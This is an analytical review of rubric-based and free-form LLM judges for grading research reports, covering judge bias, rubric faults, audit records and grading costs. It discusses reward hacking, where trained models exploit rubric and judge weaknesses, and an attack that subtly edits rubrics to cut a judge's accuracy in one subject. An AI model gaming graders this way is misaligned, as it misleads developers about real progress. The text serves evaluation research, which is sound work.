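AI judges can rank the same work very differently when essential information is missing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) studied 517 attempts at 13 programming problems by people working with AI. They gave the judges only an identifier for each problem in one set-up and the full problem statement in another. For three judges whose underlying model stayed the same, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26. With the full statement, these judges' ability to separate good attempts from bad ones rose by between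 0.13 and 0.30, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The judges had returned scores even when they weren't given the problem. A reliability test should therefore include changes that ought to alter the verdict as well as changes that shouldn't. For a research report, a developer could replace a correct figure with a wrong one and check that the relevant cell fails. A judge that ignored the report would do well on repetition and rewording tests but fail this one.

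### Length, style and the judge's own model family

The effect of length is hard to study because longer reports often contain more information. Yang and colleagues tested lengthened legal answers only in direct comparisons of two answers, so their test doesn't show whether length would have affected rubric scores less.

Written rules should help, because irrelevant paragraphs don't affect whether a report gives the right tuition figure. But a longer answer can still score higher, depending on how the total is calculated. When a table is scored by F1, adding cells raises the score only if the fraction of them that are right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, for example, adding guesses raises the score if more than 30% of them are right and lowers it if fewer are.

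When a rubric lists required points, each extra paragraph might satisfy another one and can't lower the score unless the rubric also penalises faults.

A developer can measure a judge's length bias by adding accurate but irrelevant paragraphs to a set of reports and grading them again. If more verdicts change than when the unchanged reports are regraded, the extra length is affecting the judge.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on HealthBench, which uses written rules. Gemma judges tended to overrate Gemma models, and the small Gemma 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. Even a much smaller bias could change the order of a close ranking, such as the top three in LexRubric.

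Self-preference bias was comparatively low for rules about following instructions, which are easier to verify. This suggests that specific rules reduce the bias, but comparing types of rule doesn't show how biased a free-form judge would have been on the same answers. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the systems being compared.

Self-preference may partly be a preference for a familiar style. Xu and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. Models tend to assign high probabilities to their own writing. If style does contribute, it should affect grades least when a rule requires the judge only to check whether a stated fact is present, and most when the judge must decide whether an argument is clear or convincing.

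### When systems learn to satisfy the rubric

The tests so far use changes that weren't designed to raise the score. A developer who trains a model on rubric scores rewards anything that raises them, including tricks that don't improve the answer. Researchers call exploiting such tricks reward hacking.

Picking the best of several answers creates a mild version of the same pressure. Raghavendra and colleagues had a coding model write 16 patches for each of 500 problems and kept the one with the highest rubric score. They then ran hidden tests that had played no part in the rubric:

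| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| By a judge's overall estimate of correctness | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests themselves | 65.6% |

The rubric captured 56% of the possible gain over a random choice, so its scores were still informative after this much selection. Raghavendra and colleagues also gave the judge only the problem, the rubric and the finished patch, because earlier work had found that a coding agent's written reasoning could unduly sway the grader. The same precaution makes sense for research reports, where a confident account of a thorough search doesn't prove that the findings are right.

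None of those patches was designed to fool a judge. Chen and colleagues claim in their survey that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary answers but less accurate on adversarial ones, and that this reversal wouldn't occur with holistic grading. They give no figures or citation for this, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

The proposed mechanism is reasonable. A list of criteria directs the judge towards certain features, so it may miss faults outside the list. For example, a report could make every required point and also contain invented findings that no rule covers. A free-form judge could penalise those findings, but it might also give too much credit for fluent writing, so it is far from clear that it would be harder to fool.

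As a model improves during training, more of its answers pass the same rules, and the scores stop distinguishing good answers from excellent ones. Chen and colleagues also describe research in which progress on easy criteria hid continuing weaknesses on hard ones. In the CHERRL project, researchers gave judges known biases and trained models against those judges. This let them pinpoint when the models began exploiting each bias, and they found that the exploitation developed differently depending on the bias.

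DR Tulu, a 2025 project by Shao and colleagues on training models for deep research, changes the rules during training. According to Chen and colleagues, it keeps adding positive rules that reward useful knowledge the model has newly found, and negative rules that penalise tricks that have begun to appear in its answers. To stop the list from growing without limit, DR Tulu filters the rules by how much their scores vary between answers.

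The filter makes sense because a rule that all eight reports pass adds the same amount to every score, so it is less useful for comparing them than a rule that only four pass. But all the reports may pass a rule against a serious fault because the model has stopped committing that fault, which could return if the filter removes the rule.

Changing the rules also makes progress hard to measure. If a model scores 60% under one month's rules and 70% under the next month's, it may have improved or the rules may have become easier. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping stable criteria for lasting qualities such as factual accuracy and changing only the detailed ones. A developer could also grade both versions of the model with a fixed rubric that is not used in training.

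### Whether explicit rules are easier to game and to repair

Written rules are easier to game in one respect, because anyone who sees them knows what earns points. Hiding them helps only partly, since a model in training can learn by trial and error what raises its score. A model can learn to exploit a free-form judge's unwritten preferences in the same way.

There is a stronger case that cell-by-cell grading is easier to repair. Suppose the pass rate for one rule climbs from 40% to 90% during training, while experts who read the same reports see no improvement. The developer knows which rule to examine, can rewrite it, and can regrade the stored reports on that rule alone. With a free-form judge, the developer would see only that the overall score had risen, and any change to the prompt could affect every part of the grade.

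This advantage depends on an independent check, such as expert reviews or rules kept out of training, because without one a successful exploit looks the same as real progress.

Attackers can also target the grading rules. Chen and colleagues describe an attack by Ding and colleagues (2026) that made small, natural-looking edits to a rubric. The edits reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. A developer should record every change to the rules and retest the judge on each subject separately, because an overall average could hide a drop in one subject.

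Fixing a rubric also doesn't fix a model already trained on it. Ding and colleagues found that when a model was trained on preferences from a corrupted rubric, the resulting bias remained after they replaced the rubric. The developer would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, so catching a bad rule before training starts is much cheaper.

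## Faults found in the rules, and what a grading record reveals

Most bad rules are honest mistakes rather than attacks. The rule writer leaves out something that matters, asks for something the user didn't want, or gives a minor point too much weight. Testing only the judge doesn't reveal these faults.

### Rules written by people and by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rules. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Seven judge models then picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with a human-written rubric. Human annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no rules for each request without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

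| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human rubrics beat the judges' own rubrics by 22 to 28 percentage points, about 26 on average. The judges were the same in each row, so the gap comes from the rubrics.

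The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. This is why, without a rubric, two judges did worse than guessing. Many requests also had unstated requirements, which people are better at spotting. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon even if the request doesn't say so.

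The model-written rubrics mostly had the wrong content. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human rules, and 54% to 76% of the rules they produced matched no human rule. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched rules hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since some may be sensible points the annotators left out. Sampling more rubrics didn't help, as GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. With human rules, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with only two per request to 85.3% with up to eight.

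A bad rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asked how much 120,000 in savings would come to after 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that had assumed 3%. The same can happen with research answers when a rule requires an official figure that doesn't exist.

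Human-written rubrics aren't always better, however. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for research questions in head-to-head matches. Its own automated method won 70% of its matches, an earlier automated method won 40% and human-written rubrics won 28%. The questions came from a development set, which may have favoured the new method. Still, the result suggests that a carefully designed automated process can beat human-written rubrics that were reviewed less thoroughly than those in RubricBench.

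Models also seem to vary rubric length less than experts do. *Rubricon* (2026) compares rubrics for four professional and medical benchmarks. The experts averaged between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria per task, depending on the benchmark, while one model-based method averaged between 19.5 and 22.1. The method probably padded the simpler rubrics and missed points in the more complex ones.

### Nine kinds of fault

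*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in rubrics into nine kinds, in a scheme called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The table illustrates each kind with an invented rule for comparing the University of Oregon with the University of Central Florida.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective wording | "Gives a good overview of admissions" | Graders set different standards |
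| Ungrounded check | "States the correct tuition", with no figure or source | The judge has to know the answer |
| Several requirements in one rule | "Gives the tuition, SAT range and midpoint" | Graders treat partly correct answers differently |
| Missing rule | No rule about conflicting sources | A report loses nothing by hiding a conflict |
| Misaligned rule | "Describes campus life" | The report earns credit for something the applicant didn't request |
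| Rigid rule | "Cites the university's website", when federal data would do | A valid answer fails |
| Redundant rules | Separate rules for accurate tuition and accurate costs | One error loses marks twice |
| Rule open to gaming | "Cites at least ten sources" | Irrelevant citations raise the score |
| Badly set weights | Five points for layout and one for tuition | A tidy but wrong table can win |

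The first three faults mainly reduce reliability, and the other six reduce validity.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, includes another fault called low signal, where a rubric gives nearly equal scores to answers of clearly different quality. Results in *Rubricon* suggest that this is common in model-written rubrics. Across six methods of writing rubrics for the RubricBench pairs, the two answers scored within 0.10 of each other in 38% to 54% of comparisons, although people had preferred one of them.

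Aich and colleagues tested whether these faults can be detected automatically. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks and had a model damage half the criteria in each by deleting, duplicating, merging or rewriting them. They calculated 17 measures of quality, such as how relevant the criteria were and how much they overlapped. A statistical classifier using these measures correctly identified which of eight faults was present in 75.0% of cases, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly.

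The comparison favoured the classifier, which used the change in each measure from the undamaged rubric. A developer checking a new rubric wouldn't have an undamaged version to compare it with. Claude was given only one version and also had to recognise 60 undamaged rubrics, which it did 18% of the time. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%.

Claude's errors are still a useful warning for anyone who asks a model to review a rubric. It found fault with most of the sound rubrics and didn't correctly identify any of the 60 with ungrounded checks, which are among the most serious faults in a research rubric.

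The quality measures also have weaknesses. Merging several criteria into one raised the average relevance of a rubric's criteria but made them harder to grade, so a developer who tried only to maximise relevance could end up with a worse rubric.

To check the weights, Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential. They scored the votes with a formula that Lawshe published in 1975:

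content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) / half the panel

Four votes out of five give a ratio of (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, criteria with larger weights tended to have lower ratios, so an answer could fail the criteria the panel thought most important and still score well. In a rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2, for instance, an answer that failed only the criterion weighted 2 would score 0.8, even if the panel considered that criterion essential.

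Aich and colleagues describe these rubrics as weighted backwards. But the panel was a language model, so the result shows only that GPT-5.5 disagreed with the people who wrote them. Five votes also allow only six possible ratios, and a short rubric could show a weak negative relationship by chance. The method is better suited to finding weights that a human expert should check.

### Faults found in published benchmarks

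The six items that Guha Neogi and colleagues deleted from the NoeVera rubrics gave credit for using a tool, whether or not it improved the answer. In another of their experiments, they forced their system to run a simulator on questions that didn't need one, and its average score fell from 0.68 to 0.62. A rule that rewarded every use of the simulator would have encouraged these unnecessary runs, even though they lowered the average score.

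Guha Neogi and colleagues also found faults in the answer key. They checked 18 of the 22 numerical reference values in one group of tasks against measurements on real hardware, and two disagreements led them to revise tasks. The reference values had come from the same simulator that some AI systems could use during the test, so a system could match the key by repeating the simulator's mistakes. They therefore left this group out of the overall score.

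Dhole and colleagues, whose scoring programs had mixed accuracy, found an arithmetic fault in one of them. A function that Claude wrote to grade the accuracy of medical answers set the maximum score at 20, but the points it could award added up to only 19. A perfect answer would therefore get 95% on that criterion. The error wouldn't change how the answers rank, because the program divides every score by the same maximum, but it could push a good answer below a pass mark.

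Anyone who reads the code can find this fault by adding up the points, which isn't possible with a model's unexplained score out of 20. But Dhole and colleagues didn't test how easily people could understand the programs, and longer programs with many conditions may be hard to review.

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use rubrics in its official score. The benchmark has 21 tasks in which AI agents analyse raw data on individual cells and draw a biological conclusion. The agents express their conclusions in a fixed vocabulary, and a program passes only those that exactly match the answer key. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail valid conclusions they didn't foresee. To make the key more trustworthy, they used a published finding only if they could reproduce it from the data.

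To diagnose where the agents went wrong, four judge models used rubrics to score each run on whether the agent had completed the key steps of the analysis. The judges were consistent, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between the rubric score and passing the task was only about 0.30.

Only 125 of the 1,068 runs passed, though all but two earned some rubric credit. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on the rubric, compared with 58.7% for failing runs. Even among the top tenth of runs by rubric score, only 47 of 106 passed.

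The agents often completed many of the steps and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one task, they compared tumour cells attached to immune cells with unattached tumour cells. Many found plausible differences but treated them as evidence of cause and effect, which the data couldn't establish, and no run passed. Some runs that failed other tasks may have reached valid conclusions that weren't in the answer key. Still, a developer who used the rubric score as the main grade would have rewarded a lot of careful work that ended in a wrong answer. It seems sensible to grade a research report's recommendation separately from its supporting points.

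### How one zero can change the result

The consulting benchmark in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* shows how much the final calculation can matter. Three AI systems each completed 70 tasks. Each answer had to pass an average of 14.9 yes-or-no checks, and an expert scored it from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analysis, relevance, execution and format. The total gives half the weight to the checks and half to the expert's average:

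score = 0.5 × percentage of checks passed + 0.5 × (expert average / 3) × 100

In the main version of the score, a zero on any of the five criteria makes the total zero. The benchmark also has an acceptance test, which requires an expert average of at least 2.5, at least 80% of the checks passed, and no zeros.

| | o3 deep research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
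| Average with the zero rule | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Answers with at least one zero | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Answers accepted | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The zero rule raises o3's lead over Claude from 11.3 points to 22.9, but the three systems differ little on the acceptance test. All three would disappoint a client who wants work that is ready to use, while a client who mainly wants to avoid serious failures has good reason to prefer o3.

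The published counts also show that o3 failed completely on seven answers. The paper notes that o3 had exactly seven zeros on each of the five criteria and concludes that its failures were proportional, not catastrophic. But all 35 zeros fell in only seven answers, so each of those answers must have scored zero on every criterion. The zero rule made almost no difference to o3 because those answers would have averaged less than one point without it, whereas Claude's 29 affected answers would have averaged about 28.

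The zero rule is risky because a single expert graded each answer, and experts could easily disagree by one point on a four-level scale. Suppose an answer passes 80% of the checks and gets four scores of 2 and one of 1, for a total of 70. If the expert changes the 1 to a 0, the ordinary total falls to 66.7, but the zero rule makes it 0.

A second expert reviewed each grade and could confirm, edit or return it. This would catch some errors, but the reviewer saw the original grade, so the benchmark has no measure of how often two experts would independently agree. It would be safer to have a second expert grade blind whenever the first gives a zero.

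The paper's text also contradicts its tables. In several places it ranks Claude first and o3 last, but the tables show the opposite order. According to one passage, 14 of o3's 42 answers contained a zero, while the table gives 7 of 70. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier version. A reader can resolve the conflict because the paper publishes the formula and its inputs. On average, o3 passed 60.2% of the checks and the experts gave it 1.89 out of 3. The formula turns these into a total of 61.6, which matches the table apart from rounding.

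### What an auditable record must hold

To trace and contest a grade, an outsider needs more than a list of passes and fails:

| Part of the record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Question, full answer and the model that wrote it | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Each rule, with its weight and version | Whether the standard changed |
| Passage from the answer, and from the source if the rule concerns a citation | Whether the evidence meets the rule |
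| Verdict and written reason | Where the reader and the grader disagree |
| Judge's model version, prompt and settings | Whether the judge changed |
| Formula, thresholds and exceptions | Whether the total is correct |
| Later edits, with the editor and the reason | Why a verdict changed |

Passages from the sources matter because a citation can look genuine but be useless. On the consulting benchmark's task about delivery riders in India, Claude cited a Chinese electronics datasheet and two programming questions on Stack Overflow. All the links worked, so a check for broken links would have passed them. The researchers later added a check that compares each cited website with a list of permitted sources.

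Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept an unusually complete record in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. In their "council", three models answer a question independently. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, organises the answers into notes and then writes a final answer from the notes in a separate call. They compared the council with a simpler method in which Grok combined the same three answers in one call.

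Wu and colleagues used the 100 research tasks in DRACO, a benchmark with 3,934 criteria that cover factual accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. DeepSeek Flash scored every criterion from 0 to 4 and gave a one-sentence reason for each score. Wu and colleagues saved all 15,736 scores for the council and the three individual models, along with the answers, notes and requests, and the version labels that the model providers returned.

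The version labels change how to interpret the main result. The council scored 70.98 on average, 1.87 points more than the simpler method (95% interval 0.33 to 3.48). But all 100 council answers came from a version labelled "grok-4.6-build", while 32 of the simpler method's answers came from one labelled "grok-4.6". On the 68 tasks where the labels matched, the council scored 1.69 points less than the simpler method (interval 0.62 to 2.80).

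The council's lead on the other 32 tasks must therefore have averaged about 9.4 points. This comparison shows that the overall lead may have come from a change of model, which nobody could have known without the labels. It doesn't show that the simpler method is better, because the labels don't prove that the underlying models differed, and Wu and colleagues chose the comparison after the experiment.

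The criterion scores also show that the council lost details when it combined the answers. It covered 99.1% of the positive criteria that all three models had met but only 51.1% of those that just one had met. The simpler method covered even fewer of the second group, 43.7%. A developer could use this result, which an overall score wouldn't reveal, to improve how the system keeps rare details.

Saved scores are hard to interpret without the formula that combines them. Suppose an answer scores 4 on a criterion worth 10 points, 2 on one worth 5 points, and 3 on a fault with a weight of −10. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, the total is 100 × (40 + 10 − 30) / 60, or 33.3. If the formula instead counted a score of 3 or 4 as a full pass and anything lower as a fail, the same scores would give 100 × (10 − 10) / 15, or 0.

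In one case, the grading record raises doubts about the rules. The question was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. In its notes, the council rejected any ranking of two insurers without a comparison of their policy wording, so the final answer gave only conditional advice. The answer scored 1 out of 4 on the criterion for ranking providers. It also scored 1 on whether the budget was feasible, partly because it repeatedly cautioned that €15,000 might not be enough.

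The council may have been too cautious, or the rules may have penalised justified caution, as in the savings example. The record doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows an insurance expert the two criteria to examine.

One weakness of the record is that the judge's reason didn't have to quote the answer, though it did have to cite evidence or describe what was missing. The council's answers averaged 4,746 words, so a reader checking a verdict may have to search for the relevant passage.

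### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdicts

A written reason can describe the answer accurately without explaining why the judge reached its verdict. In the council study, the prompt required each score to come before its reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the score. DeepSeek Flash may have reasoned before writing either, but its one-sentence reason might not match that reasoning.

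Putting the reason first lets it affect the verdict, and Pan and colleagues found that this made judges more accurate. But the verdict may still not follow from the reason. Zhang and colleagues describe judges that applied human-written rules correctly and then ignored the result. One rubric required complete, ready-to-use code. The judge noted that the second answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

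In another case, the rules required a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. The judge noted that neither answer met this requirement, then chose the one that satisfied the other four of the five rules. In a third case, both answers about drinking enough water passed every rule, so the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

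All three failures happened when the judge turned its verdicts on individual rules into an overall choice. A developer can stop the judge from overriding its own verdicts by having it grade only the rules and leaving the final choice to a program. The program could reject any answer that fails a mandatory rule and report a tie as a tie, but it couldn't correct a wrong verdict on an individual rule.

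A developer can alter a fact and grade the answer again to check whether the judge is ignoring the report. The same test can show whether a cited passage affected the verdict. Suppose a judge passes a tuition cell and cites the sentence that gives the fee. If the developer deletes every mention of the fee and the judge still passes the cell, the cited sentence wasn't necessary for the verdict.

This test is too slow to run on every cell, but a developer could use it on a sample, especially for rules with large weights. For the remaining cells, a reader can still check whether the judge's written reason accurately describes the answer, even if something else led to the verdict.

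## What each way of grading costs

With a cell-by-cell grader, the developer pays once per question for the rules and often an answer key. A free-form judge avoids this cost. Both methods also incur a fee for the judge model on every answer, and changes in facts or judge models add maintenance costs. In nearly every case, people's time costs far more than running the model.

### Writing the rules

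Published figures range from about two to 28 hours per question, but they cover different work:

| Benchmark | Hours per question | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 28 | Building the whole benchmark, with people writing everything |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 3 | Specialists' review of rules that a model drafted |
| WideSearch | 2.33 | One person answering the question once |

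*ResearchRubrics* took over 2,800 hours of work for 101 questions and 2,593 rules, or about 65 minutes per rule. One expert proposed each question and its rules, a second worked with the first until they approved both the question and the rules, and a third reviewed the result. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but they weren't specialists in the subject of each question. Specialists' time would probably cost more.

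Specialists spent over 400 hours on the 9,430 rules in DeepResearch Bench II, or about 2.5 minutes per rule. That is about 1/25 of the time per rule in ResearchRubrics, but not all of the difference comes from having a model write the first draft. The ResearchRubrics figure includes time spent inventing the questions, while the DeepResearch Bench II figure leaves out the work of annotators who cleaned up the rules before the specialists saw them.

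The WideSearch figure of 2.33 hours is a minimum for an answer key, which took several people to compile. Even so, with an average of 1,470 cells, it works out to about six seconds per cell. Each cell takes little time because one source can fill many cells and one rule covers a whole column.

At $60 an hour, the three figures come to about $1,680, $180 and $140 per question.

### Grading one answer

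In ResearchRubrics, reports averaged about 10,200 tokens from OpenAI's system and 12,200 from Google's, and questions averaged 26 rules each. A judge that checks 25 rules in separate calls reads a 10,000-token report 25 times, or 250,000 tokens in total, compared with little more than 10,000 if it checks them all in one call.

How much this changes the bill depends on the model's prices. The table below assumes $1 per million input tokens, $5 per million output tokens and a 90% discount on cached input. Each rule is 40 tokens long, each verdict with its reason is 60, and the free-form judge writes 300.

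| Method | Input tokens | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form judge | 10,000 | 1.2 cents |
| 25 rules in one call | 11,000 | 1.9 cents |
| Five calls with five rules each | 51,000 | 5.9 cents |
| 25 separate calls | 251,000 | 25.9 cents |
| 25 separate calls with caching | 251,000 | 4.3 cents |

With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when another call starts with the same text, so the report must come before the rule in the prompt. The developer should also let the first call finish before sending the other 24, or there may be nothing stored for them to reuse.

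Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output. A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add 6.3 cents for 25 rules, more than the total cost of the cached calls.

"Batching" can mean grouping several rules in one call, as in the third row. Peng and colleagues found that this improves efficiency but reduces accuracy. Batching can also mean accepting slower results in return for a discount. At half price, the 25 uncached calls would cost 12.9 cents. The delay matters less for a benchmark that runs overnight than for a training run that needs each grade before its next step.

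A long rubric is expensive even in one call. *RubriX* (2026) points out that a judge with the rubric in its prompt must reprocess all of it for every judgment. At 40 tokens each, the 306 rules in an average DRBench Pro task would take 12,240 tokens, more than a 10,000-token report.

### Measured bills

Pan and colleagues warn that separate calls and written reasons cost more, but don't measure by how much. Rao and Callison-Burch measured the extra cost for 5,003 verdicts in September 2026, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Separate calls cost 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek ratio is low partly because the company that resold access charged a larger markup on the whole-rubric run. At DeepSeek's own prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

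These ratios are much smaller than 25 because most of the texts were short, so rereading them cost little compared with writing the verdicts. The ratios should be larger for long reports, especially without caching.

The choice of judge affected the bill more than the number of calls did. With separate calls, the 5,003 verdicts cost about $1.80 with Luna, $4.20 with DeepSeek and $20.50 with Gemini.

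Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, graded everything for 6.3 cents. Its price is $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so reading a 10,000-token report would cost about 0.04 cents. In 27 accuracy comparisons with the three language models, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four.

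Decision models look attractive for large benchmarks, but nobody in this study tested them on long research reports. Their output also includes no reasons, so an outsider would have less to check.

A developer could use a decision model first and send only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge. This approach matched the best language-model judge for less than half the cost on seven of nine test sets, but on only four when the language models read whole rubrics, which made them cheaper. It was barely more accurate than the best single judge, because the language models also made 96% of Jev's most confident errors.

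### Code instead of a judge

Scoring with code is even faster. Dhole and colleagues report that scoring programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.0088 seconds per evaluation, compared with 1.688 seconds for a Qwen3-30B judge. At those speeds, a million evaluations run one after another would take about two and a half hours with code and about 20 days with the judge.

The 192-fold speed-up is the highest average among nine sets of programs. The sets that used text-analysis tools were only 2 to 14 times faster than the judge. One set was 327 times faster on medical answers, but some of its tool functions did little or nothing, and it picked the better answer only 43% of the time.

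### Buying accuracy with computation

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much computation several aids add to a judge's work. The judges were small Qwen 3 models, which chose the better of two answers in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table averages these four categories for the largest judge, which has four billion parameters.

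| Aid | Computation relative to no aid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 79.1% |
| Rubric | 1.3 | 84.0% |
| Reference answer | 1.4 | 85.3% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1.8 | 89.7% |
| Combining several runs | 3.0 | 80.0% |
| Seven worked examples | 8.2 | 83.6% |

The rubric added nearly five points and took about 30% more computation. Seven worked examples added slightly less and took more than eight times the computation, because the judge had to read them all for every comparison. Reasoning added the most, so a developer with a small judge should probably turn it on before lengthening the prompt.

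Using a rubric raised accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety questions but lowered it slightly on ordinary chat, and the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained only about one point overall. Jayarao and colleagues wrote their rubrics for categories of question, not for individual questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a research rubric listing the expected facts would help.

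Combining several runs tripled the computation but improved the result by less than one point. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting consistently helped when judges checked individual rules, but with diminishing returns.

### The saving over human graders

Dev and colleagues at RAND estimate that their best automated grader cost over a thousand times less than non-experts, while being at least as accurate. The appendix gives these figures for one full round of grading:

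| | 47 school essays | 48 biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Human cost at $60 an hour | $300 | $240 |
| GPT-4.1 time | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 cost | $0.19 | $0.16 |

The model was about 1,500 times cheaper on both tasks. It was 1,800 times faster on the essays and 900 times faster on the biology answers, so the report's claim of a thousandfold saving in time holds only for the essays.

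The $60 is what RAND paid its own administrative and research assistants. At the $15.98 an hour that Dev and colleagues calculate for the crowdwork site Prolific, workers would cost about 400 times as much as the model on both tasks. The appendix gives a ratio of 726 for the essays, but its figures of $79.90 and $0.19 imply about 420.

The model's costs are based on OpenAI's July 2025 prices, with caching discounts but no discount for slower processing. They leave out the cost of the expert grades needed to check whether the grader works. Three experts graded each biology answer. Even if they worked as fast as the assistants for the same pay, their grades would cost $720, the same as 4,500 runs of the automated grader.

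GPT-4.1 gave each score in a single call that included the full rubric. The estimate therefore measures how much a model saves over a human grader, not whether cell-by-cell grading is cheaper than a free-form judge.

### Upkeep

An answer key for past concerts rarely needs checking, but one for current tuition fees needs it every year. Answering all 200 WideSearch questions again would take one person 466 hours and cost about $28,000. It is much cheaper to mark the columns that can change and recheck only those, or to limit the question to a fixed time period, as DeepResearch Bench II does.

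When a developer switches to a new judge model, the main expense is regrading old answers so that scores stay comparable. Regrading 30,000 stored reports at 4.3 cents each would cost about $1,300. The developer can test the new judge on the same human-labelled cells as the old one at no extra labelling cost. If a rule changes, though, people have to relabel the cells it applies to.

Judge models can change without notice. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their two set-ups eight days apart under undated model names, and they acknowledge that an update in between could have affected the comparison. If the provider offers a dated version, using it lets the developer decide when to pay for regrading.

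### When rules pay for themselves

The number of answers to a question at which its rules have paid for themselves is:

break-even number = *F* / (*c*_judge − *c*_rules)

*F* is the cost of writing and maintaining the rules, *c*_judge is the cost of grading an answer with the method the rules would replace, and *c*_rules is the cost of grading it with the rules. If *c*_rules is higher than *c*_judge, the rules never pay for themselves on grading costs alone. A criterion judge usually costs more per answer than a free-form judge. At the table's assumed prices, every way of applying the 25 rules costs more than the free-form judge's 1.2 cents.

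Grading with code can cost less per answer than using a free-form judge, but the saving is tiny. Even if code grades a table for almost nothing, a $140 answer key recovers its cost only after about 12,000 answers to the same question.

The comparison with a human expert is very different, because the specialists in Han and colleagues' study took an hour and a half per report. The judge's fee is negligible next to the cost of that time. If the same people write the rules, their hourly rate cancels out, and the break-even number of reports is roughly the hours spent writing rules divided by 1.5. That is about two reports for rules that take three hours to write and 19 for rules that take 28.

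An expert should therefore grade a one-off report directly. For a benchmark question with 300 answers, expert grading would take 450 hours and cost $27,000 at $60 an hour. Using even the most expensive rules would cut the cost to about $1,700, including the judge's fees.

Few developers would pay experts to grade 300 answers to one question, though. The realistic alternative to rules is a free-form judge, which would grade them all for about $3.50. Rules are then worth the extra cost only if they lead to better decisions or give the developer useful information, such as which facts a system keeps getting wrong.

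### The price of a wrong grade

The same formula can account for mistakes if each cost per answer includes the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose a free-form judge leads to a wrong decision on 10% of answers and a criterion judge on 6%, and each mistake wastes 20 minutes of an engineer's time, or $20. The expected cost per answer is $2.01 with the free-form judge and $1.24 with the criterion judge, a saving of 77 cents.

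| Rules | Cost of writing | Break-even number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, specialists review | $180 | 234 |
| People write everything | $1,680 | about 2,200 |

With 300 answers per question, the reviewed drafts would pay for themselves, but the fully human rules wouldn't. This result depends heavily on the assumed error rates, which a developer would have to measure. If the rules led to more wrong decisions than the free-form judge, as could happen with rubrics like those in the lawyers' study, they wouldn't pay for themselves however many answers were graded.

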